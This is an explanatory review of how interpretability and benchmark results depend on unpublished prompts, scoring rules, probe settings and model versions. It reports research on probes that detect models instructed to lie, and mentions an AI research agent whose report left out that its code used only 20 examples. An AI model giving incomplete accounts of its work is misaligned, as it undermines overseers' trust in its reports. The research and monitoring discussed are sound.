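# Reproducing interpretability results when prompts, probe settings and training data are not published

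## What an interpretability result consists of and what it means to reproduce one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The developers of a language model write the training procedure, and training then sets the model's billions of numerical parameters. A developer can therefore know that a model answers geography questions well without knowing which parts of it produce the answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find out. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into components, propose a role for each and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept, such as truth or deception, and look for components that correspond to it.

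An interpretability result is a claim about a model's internals, based on an experiment. The experiment depends on the prompts, the settings of the measurement method, and the text used to train the model. Papers often leave out some of these details, and what an outsider can still check depends on which ones are missing.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors enter the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken to a shared memory: each layer reads from it and adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of layer *l* as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

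x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention part has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next.

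An activation is a number that the model computes at a given layer and text position while it processes an input. Activations change with the prompt even though the model's parameters stay fixed, so any measurement of activations depends on both the model and the prompt.

### Four instruments

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations at some layer and fits the classifier to them. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5. A high score shows that the information is present at that layer but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it.

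Activation patching tests whether a model uses an activation to produce its output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one, copies an activation from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Researchers use these interventions to look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. A much-studied example is a set of attention heads in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's behaviour.

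Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address another problem, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that approximates an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Its training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstructed vector and *a* lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises using many features at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has numbers. Because the SAE has its own training text and random starting point, a finding made through it depends on the SAE's training run as well as the original model's.

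Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to change the output. Researchers usually build the vector from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative content, the steering vectors come from whichever layer had the largest effect under patching, so the steering result depends on every choice in the patching step. In concept injection, a special use of steering, the experimenter steers a model towards a concept and asks whether it notices.

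### A result as the output of a function

All of these experiments fit one piece of notation:

R = F(M, D, S)

R is the result, and F is the procedure that produced it. M is the model, which depends on its training data and its seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) similarly defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. D is the prompt set, meaning the exact inputs with their templates and system messages. S is the settings, meaning any choice the analyst makes in running the method. A specification is a complete combination of prompts and settings.

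Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) give a similar formula for circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They define a circuit as what remains after a selection rule, with its own thresholds, is applied to importance scores averaged over a dataset. They conclude that a circuit is never a product of the model alone.

Take an invented example. A team reports that layer 14 of a certain open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) represents whether a statement is true. The evidence is a probe at that layer, which separates true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.95. A second team that wants to run F again has to know a good deal more than that:

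- About M: which release of the model the first team used, the raw one or the one tuned for chat, and at what numerical precision it ran. The second team can do without the training text and the seed, because the download already contains their effect. It will miss them once it asks whether other models would show the same thing.
- About D: the statements, the wording around each one, any system message, the source of the true and false labels, the statements that the team discarded, and which of the rest served to fit the probe and which to test it.
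- About S: whether the probe read the last token or an average over all of them, what kind of classifier it was, how the team rescaled the activations, the seed for the random split, and how layer 14 came to be the layer. If the team tried every layer and kept the best score on the test statements, some of the 0.95 is luck.

With a closed model, whose parameters only the developer can inspect, the second team could not run F even with every item on the list.

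### How a complete paper can leave F undefined

An ordinary reader would not notice if most of that list were left out. A paper can give its hypothesis, method, result and conclusion in good order, and two competent programmers may still turn its method section into different experiments.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices involved in any circuit ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to remove whole components or only connections between them, what value to replace them with, which text positions to intervene on, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven well-known studies and found no two that agreed on all six. The sentence "we ablated everything outside the circuit" specifies the last choice but not most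 of the others.

Arithmetic can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a paper reports that a circuit recovers, on average, some percentage of the full model's preference for the right name. On one prompt, the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits and the circuit by 2. On another, the model prefers it by 1 and the circuit by 1.5. Averaging across prompts before dividing gives 1.75 / 2.5, or 70%. Dividing first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. Both calculations fit the paper's description. On the GPT-2 name circuit, Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher percentages than averaging first, the method the circuit's discoverers had used.

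A report's text and its code sometimes differ. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined a report in which an AI research agent gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. A rerun that followed the written instructions got 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, and its report did not mention this. The omission had not inflated the result, since the rerun's correlation was higher, but readers could not tell from the report which experiment had produced the 0.66. Bai and colleagues also examined the public code for a human-written paper on erasing concepts from language models, and found no code for training the probes whose results the paper reports.

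### Three ways to repeat a result

Researchers use the terms for repeating experiments inconsistently. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, at one point swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match the usage of other sciences. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) includes several conflicting definitions. One of them, by Drummond, is "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", which is close to the reverse of the common definition. There are three different activities to distinguish, whatever they are called.

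Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again with the same model, data, code and settings. When it fails, the cause may be a lost file, a newer software library or an unrecorded seed. The published code may also never have produced the published number. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) note in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. A failed reproduction is a reason to distrust the record of the experiment, but an outsider can learn little about the model from it alone.

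Re-implementation means writing new code for an experiment from its description, using the same model and data. A failure points to a gap in the description or a bug in one of the two programs, and without the original code it is hard to tell which. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls re-implementation "independent" reproducibility, as opposed to "dependent" reproducibility. Raff and colleagues instead group new code and new data together under replicability. They call replicability highly understudied and attribute this to the labour of rewriting code from scratch.

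Replication tests the same claim with new prompts, new data or another model. Of the three, a failed replication is the most informative about the claim and the hardest to interpret. If the truth probe breaks down on statements about chemistry, the original 0.95 may have been an accident, the probe may have picked up something narrower than truth, such as whether a city and a country often occur together in text, or the chemistry statements may have been badly labelled. When the replication uses another model, it is also unclear what would count as the same finding. Trott points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two separately trained models. He followed heads that attend to the preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine seeds of each. The heads emerged at about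 the same stage of training across these models, but their positions varied much more. A replication that looked for the heads at a fixed depth might therefore fail where one that looked at when they emerged would succeed.

AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a hypothesis about a model, chooses its own data, model, method and score, and then checks whether a supported conclusion still holds with a different method, dataset or model. They tried its experimental side on 16 published papers and call this reproduction, but it is closer to replication to the extent that the agents choose their own D and S.

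### Rerunning code and rewriting it

Published code defines F completely, including the choices that its authors never noticed making. If it runs and returns the published number, the result has been reproduced. The number can still be wrong, because a rerun carries over any error or bias in the code and data, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out. Raff and colleagues give an example from metric learning, the training of networks to judge similarity. Researchers had credited their gains to a new method when they had also changed the optimiser and parts of the network. Anyone could have rerun their code and got the same misleading gains.

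Rewriting the code tests an experiment's design choices better than rerunning it, because the second programmer has to make each choice again and is more likely to notice any that make no sense. One researcher who has exactly re-implemented other people's interpretability experiments reports that many AI safety papers contain important bugs and poor design decisions, which usually go unnoticed. This is one person's experience, not a measured rate. The researcher adds that re-implementation takes a lot of time and earns little reward, which would explain why so few people do it.

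Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on tiny models whose programs researchers had written by hand, so the right circuit was supposedly known. The methods failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues later found that the reference circuit for one of these models, which outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x", assumed a different kind of ablation from the one the methods used. The reference circuit included a connection that carries only information about position in the text, which is identical for every prompt. Ablating the connection by setting it to zero destroys that information, which suggests that it belongs to the circuit, but replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, which suggests that it does not. The reference circuit assumed the first kind of ablation, and the three methods used the second. Miller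 and colleagues redrew the reference circuit using the second kind. They also adapted two of the methods, which had worked on whole components, to work on connections as the third already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Rerunning the original code would not have exposed the mismatch. Miller and colleagues conclude more broadly that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because the answer also depends on the kind of ablation.

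### Sampling variance and robustness

Suppose the second team has everything it needs and reproduces the 0.95. It draws 500 fresh statements about cities from the same source and gets 0.91. It then returns to the original statements, reads the probe at layer 18 instead of layer 14, and gets 0.78. Méloux and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of instability. The first is variance, the change in R when M and S stay fixed and D is a new sample from the same source. The second concerns robustness, which is about how R changes when M and D stay fixed and S changes.

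To measure variance, they use the bootstrap. They make 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and run the whole circuit search on each. To test robustness, they change the scoring method, the averaging method and the intervention. They count the choice of corrupted input under robustness, although it is an input, because it defines the comparison in the experiment. The border between D and S is therefore partly a convention. Circuits were unstable in both the variance and robustness tests, and two circuits from resampled prompts shared on average only about 56% of their combined connections.

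More prompts will reduce the variance but won't improve robustness, because probes at layers 14 and 18 would give different numbers even with unlimited statements. An error bar that comes from resampling prompts therefore covers only one specification. Robustness can be tested with a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible specification and reports how the conclusion varies. An outsider needs the original prompts, or the program that generated them, to check the variance, and needs the settings and the reasons behind them to check robustness, including the layers and thresholds that the original authors tried and dropped.

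## Prompts, scoring and sampling in findings about what models can do

A capability score, such as 80% on a set of security questions, is also a result of the form R = F(M, D, S), except that the researcher reads the model's text instead of its activations. Many interpretability results depend on such scores. A team looking for the circuit behind a task must first show that the model can do the task, and concept injection experiments use as evidence what the model writes in response to whichever prompts the experimenters tried.

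### From a question to a score

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with reference answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model *m* as a chain of steps:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the set of questions and reference answers, P turns the questions into prompts, I runs the model, E extracts and marks its answers, and A combines the marks. D is narrower here than in R = F(M, D, S), where it also includes the wording that P adds. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, changing one step at a time where they could.

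A prompt template is the fixed text around each question. The template for CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks, showed the desired answer format with a literal placeholder in it. Four of the ten models gave unusable answers with this template. Two mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder and one continued writing the instructions. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers from all four.

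Researchers often add solved examples to the prompt, but whether these will help is hard to predict. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), a test of calculations for electricity grids, compared prompts with and without one textbook example. The example raised the average error of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 73% and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 13%.

A system message is a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Providers of chat products usually keep theirs hidden, so a paper that tests such a product cannot publish it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems through their chat websites and through the programming interface (API) that most researchers use. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average. Adding publicly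 circulated versions of the hidden system messages made the API's answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the websites' answers, but it did not close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes reached the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models.

Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature between 0 and 0.7 for four current models on two benchmarks and found no significant change in accuracy. Temperature can matter more for a model that barely manages to follow the answer format. The CyberMetric paper specifies a temperature of 1, but its released code in effect uses greedy decoding. Berriche and colleagues found a 40-point difference between these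 two settings for Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in security, largely because the model followed the answer format under only one of them.

Even the limit on answer length can greatly change a score. SecEval, another of the audited benchmarks, allowed five tokens per answer, but the service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The scoring code searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

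Two surveys of software-engineering research have counted how often papers report these choices. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) covers 286 papers from three leading conferences. About 70% printed their prompts word for word, but only 16% gave the exact version of the model. Fewer than half mentioned refining their prompts, so readers of the rest cannot tell how many wordings the researchers tried. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 papers, of which 50 gave their prompts or templates, 29 gave the temperature and 14 gave other sampling settings. Eight gave no model name more specific than a label such as "ChatGPT".

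Neither survey counted how often papers publish the rules for extracting and marking answers. Berriche and colleagues did include those rules among nine settings they looked for in each of their eight benchmarks. They could not recover 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone.

### One set of answers, two scores

Suppose a model answers four multiple-choice questions, and the correct option is B each time. One scoring rule accepts only the letter B as the whole response, while another accepts any response that begins with B.

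| Response | Whole response is "B" | Begins with "B" | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | right | right | right |
| B. The log shows repeated failed logins. | wrong | right | right |
| The answer is B. | wrong | wrong | right |
| Both C and D apply. | wrong | right | wrong |
| **Score** | **25%** | **75%** | **75%** |

The strict rule misses two good answers. The loose rule gives the same total as the human reader, but only because its two mistakes cancel out.

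The scoring rule can greatly change a model's score. RedSage-Bench, a security benchmark, reports several scores for the same responses without identifying the main one. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did.

Researchers can also mark multiple-choice questions without reading the model's written answers, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options and taking the most probable one as its answer. On RedSage-Bench, Google's open-weight Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by its written answers and 86.6% by its probabilities, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% by written answers and 59.2% by probabilities. Either model could therefore appear better by a wide margin, depending on which method a paper reported.

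Researchers also disagree about how to handle an answer that the code cannot read. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, a 2025 paper on how benchmarks are put together, counts it as wrong, because following the format instruction partly tests ability in the language concerned. For one small Gemma model, the code could not extract an answer from 98% of Korean responses and 13% of English ones, so this decision strongly affects any comparison of the two languages. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) instead passes an unreadable answer to a judge, a second language model that decides which option the response indicates, and drops the question if the judge cannot tell. It also records which method produced each mark.

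Dropping unreadable answers without a fallback can badly distort a score. On one task in Berriche and colleagues' audit, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were right. The official score was therefore 100%, but it would be 0.2% if every question were counted.

The choice of scoring rule matters even when every answer is readable. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) marked the same 615 questions under a standard rule and a stricter "complete answer" rule. Under the stricter rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 88.4% to 49.6%, and the newer Claude Fable 5's fell from 88.0% to 50.9%. The two models also changed order, although the gaps between them are well within the margins of error.

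### How much the wording matters

Early work on formatting made the problem look severe. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for a prompt by changing separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When one LLaMA-2 model beat another of a different size by at least two points under one format, there was about a 14% chance that another format would reverse the result by at least two points.

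Those models are now old, and the main results came from comparing the probabilities of answer options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, suspected that such scoring caused much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both by conventional rules and with a judge model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. For the four open-weight models, using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that the templates rank the models identically.

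On a set of mathematics problems, the conventional marking code could recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were nearly as stable as the judge's. This supports the view that rigid marking caused the instability elsewhere.

Stable averages can hide changes in individual answers, though. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of answers to check the judge. The verdict on whether the model was right was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, and for 52% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A circuit study that keeps only the questions a model answers correctly would therefore keep different questions under different templates.

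The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions of widely used benchmarks without changing the right answers, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. For each type of alteration they recorded the worst drop in accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Spaces, quotation marks or newlines around the prompt | Paraphrases |
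|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues reworded prompts cleanly, and in Brittlebench clean paraphrases also lowered most models' scores very little, with GPT-5 as the exception. Damaged text lowered every model's score by several points. The middle column may matter most for reproducibility, because blank lines and quotation marks easily get lost when an author copies a prompt into a paper. They also lowered scores most for small open-weight models, which interpretability researchers study most often.

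Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. Write Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y splits into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question:

Var(Y) = Var_questions(mean of Y) + Mean_questions(variance of Y across versions)

Suppose a model answers two questions, getting one right in all ten versions and the other right in five. The total variance is 0.1875. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125, so the prompt accounts for two-thirds of the total. By this measure, the prompt's share was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect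 of wording from random variation between runs. The share can also be large when the score changes little, because a model that makes few mistakes has little total variance.

Other recent tests found that prompts had small effects. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) put 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test to several models with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this high left little room for the prompts to make a difference. The technical report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from Nvidia, is more informative because it includes some harder benchmarks. It varied the wording, the answer format and the position of the question, and averaged eight runs per prompt. Across three open models and four benchmarks, the standard deviation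 between prompts ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 points.

If the scoring is sound, a clean rewording of the prompt could therefore explain a difference of one or two points between current models, but is unlikely to explain a difference of ten on its own. Scoring remains the larger risk. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the whole procedure, nine of their ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

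### Attempts to reproduce studies of commercial models

Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun experiments from papers at two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 85 papers they examined, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those had code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 could be run after reasonable repairs. None of the five reproduced fully, and only two reproduced in part.

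A published number passed if it fell within the middle 95% of the results from repeated runs, up to 30 for each study. One paper had reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages. In 15 new runs, the range was 45.6% to 55.3%. Another paper had proposed enriching prompts for summarising code. In the new runs, the enriched prompts still beat the ordinary ones for Java but did worse for Python and PHP, which changed the paper's conclusion. The most successful case was a tool for reading computer logs, where 25 of 32 published values fell within the new range and most of the others came close.

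These failures do not show that the original numbers were wrong, because the reruns may have used different model versions. The translation paper named only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which dated version to use, and the code-summary paper was equally vague about GPT-3.5. If the versions did differ, the reruns were partly replications. The failures also show how quickly materials decay, since half of the papers with an official badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later.

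### Models that change or disappear

At least four of the 18 studies used models that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so those experiments cannot be repeated, even with full documentation. An outsider can still test the claim on a newer model, but a different result would be weak evidence against the original.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine provide dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times, so a paper that gives only that name has not identified its model. Even when a paper gives a dated name, readers have to trust the company, because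 Abraham and Bucknall found none that lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

Outsiders can detect some changes to a model served through an API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares their averages over two periods and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In trials on small models, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

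Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 API endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Naming an open-weight model is therefore not enough to reproduce a result if the researcher ran it on someone else's servers. Their detection method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, as 23% did in one large model marketplace.

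### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, often gives different answers when repeated, because computers round numbers. Many models run in BF16, a compact number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can then change the total of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to the next value, about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first leaves 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1.

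The order of addition depends on how the hardware divides up the work. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. Users cannot see or control the batch size.

A rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The two answers then diverged, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. This can happen at many more points when a model reasons at length before answering.

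Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always with greedy decoding. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model with seven billion parameters had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, which is fewer than three problems because the test has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. The variation on AIME disappeared with FP32, a number format that keeps about seven digits.

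Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run, and otherwise reporting several runs at a higher temperature with error bars. Software can also make the calculation independent of the batch, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this has a downside. Users of a closed model cannot use FP32 or batch-independent software unless the provider adopts it, but they can still do several runs and publish an average, with error bars, that others can hope to match.

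The same rounding affects activations, but its effects should usually be smaller there. When a probe runs on a fixed text, the model does not choose any tokens, so a small error cannot change the text. It can when the probe runs on text that the model has just written.

### Keeping test questions secret

Researchers sometimes have a good reason not to publish their prompts. Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include published tests. A model that has seen the questions, or close paraphrases of them, may score well from memory. Withholding the questions keeps the test useful for future models.

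Outsiders also can't check the reference answers for mistakes when the questions are hidden. Berriche and colleagues looked for errors in the reference answers of their benchmarks by picking out questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check of 998 such questions confirmed 238 errors. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found valid synonyms missing from its answer lists when many models kept giving the same "wrong" reply.

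One compromise is to publish only some of the questions. The developers of SecBench, a security benchmark, describe 47,910 questions and have published 3,000. Outsiders can check how the published questions are written and marked, but they have to assume that the rest are similar. The published sample may also be less useful than its size suggests. Berriche and colleagues could use only the 661 multiple-choice questions in English.

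Another approach is to keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, includes the date each problem appeared, so researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The questions can then be public, but each set goes out of date, and scores from different periods are not directly comparable. A benchmark's owner can also keep the questions private and run other people's models on them, but outsiders then have to rely on the owner's procedure.

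These reasons for secrecy don't apply to the template, the sampling settings or the scoring code, which a team can publish without revealing the questions. The case for secrecy is weaker for most interpretability studies. Publishing the prompts cannot contaminate a finished model, so a team that examines one has reason to withhold them only if it plans to use them on later models.

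## Probes: how training examples, layer and fitting choices change what is detected

Probes have the simplest mathematics of the four instruments. Most are regularised logistic regressions. For an activation vector *x*, the probe computes a score *s* and converts it into a probability *p*:

s = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The researcher runs *n* labelled texts through the model and chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise

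(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, pᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

The loss is −log pᵢ for a text with label 1 and −log(1 − pᵢ) for a text with label 0, so it is largest when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training texts.

Two teams can follow this formula and train probes that detect different things. The formula does not specify where the texts and labels come from, which layer and tokens supply *x*, how large λ is, what score counts as a detection, or which texts the team keeps for testing.

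### Labels, tokens, penalty and threshold

A team training a probe to detect lying has to decide which answers to label as lies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told four sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and labelled each answer by the instruction. When told to lie, the models still gave the right answer in 29–41% of cases. Labelling answers by whether they were true would have put those cases in the honest class. In the two models that Kumar checked, the probe detected these failed lies as reliably as successful ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. It had learned to detect when a model had been told to lie, whether or not the model did so.

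The next choice is how to produce one score for a response when each token has its own activation vector at each layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including the average score over all tokens, the highest score, the last token's score and the highest average within a sliding window. If one token in the middle of a ten-token response scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5, the maximum is 5 and the last-token score is 0.

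*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured how probe performance in 20 domains depends on which tokens are read and how they are combined. Reading the last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, taking the maximum gave 0.885, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. Averaging over the response alone gave 0.932, so most of the loss from averaging came from including the prompt.

The strength of the regularisation is easy to misreport. Some software uses a setting called C, which is inversely proportional to λ, so a larger C means weaker regularisation. Some code sums the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, which makes the same λ a thousandth as strong when there are 1,000 examples. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If one dimension of *x* has values a hundred times larger than another's, the probe can use it with a much smaller weight and incur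 almost no penalty. Rescaling every dimension to the same spread before fitting will therefore produce a different probe.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working detector also needs a threshold. Suppose a probe gives three honest texts scores of −3, −2 and −1 and three deceptive ones 1, 2 and 3, and the team sets the threshold at 0. If every score rises by 4 in a new style of writing, the order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 1, but the detector flags every honest text. AUROC can also rank probes differently from F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms at a chosen threshold. Of four probe variants in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), the one with the highest AUROC, 0.906, had an F1 of 0.50, while another had an AUROC of 0.892 and an F1 of 0.54.

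### Choosing the best layer

A model with 40 layers allows 40 probes, and a paper may report only the best. Suppose that every layer has a true accuracy of 0.80 and that the team tests each probe on 100 items. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

The highest of 40 independent scores lies, on average, about 2.16 standard errors above the true value:

0.80 + 2.16 × 0.04 ≈ 0.89

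The team would then report 0.89 for a layer that is no better than the other 39. With 1,000 test items, the best score would average about 0.83.

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. Neighbouring layers therefore hold similar activations, and their probes tend to fail on the same items. If measurement errors had a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of layers, the expected gain from picking the best layer would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32. The best of 40 layers would then average about 0.83, even with 100 items.

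Choosing the layer on the test data raises the reported score by an amount that varies widely. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models trained on electrical recordings of the brain, made 36 comparisons between choosing the layer on the test data and choosing it on separate validation data. Using validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine comparisons, a middle layer appeared to outperform the output layer when the choice was made on test data, but fell behind it when the choice was made on validation data. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and found smaller average gains, from 0.001 to 0.019 depending on the task.

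Choosing the best layer should bring only small gains when many layers are about equally good. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that the top three candidate layers in each model it tested differed by less than 0.015 on its measure. The choice of layer also stops mattering when the task is too easy. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes scored close to 1 at every depth on one dataset. On a harder dataset, using the best layer instead of the last added 0.9 to 6.0 points.

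If probes score equally well at many layers, a claim about one layer is hard to reproduce, even when the score is stable. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training data and then scores it on held-out data. Over 50 random splits, this procedure chose layer 30 in 16 cases and layer 29 in 13. When Kumar resampled the data for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from 9 to 61.

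The selected layer also depends on which layers are candidates. For the main results, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers to avoid picking up the system prompt directly, but included them when resampling. In the 34-layer model, the main procedure selected layer 33, while the median selection across resamples was layer 6. A reader told only which layer was selected cannot tell which procedure was used.

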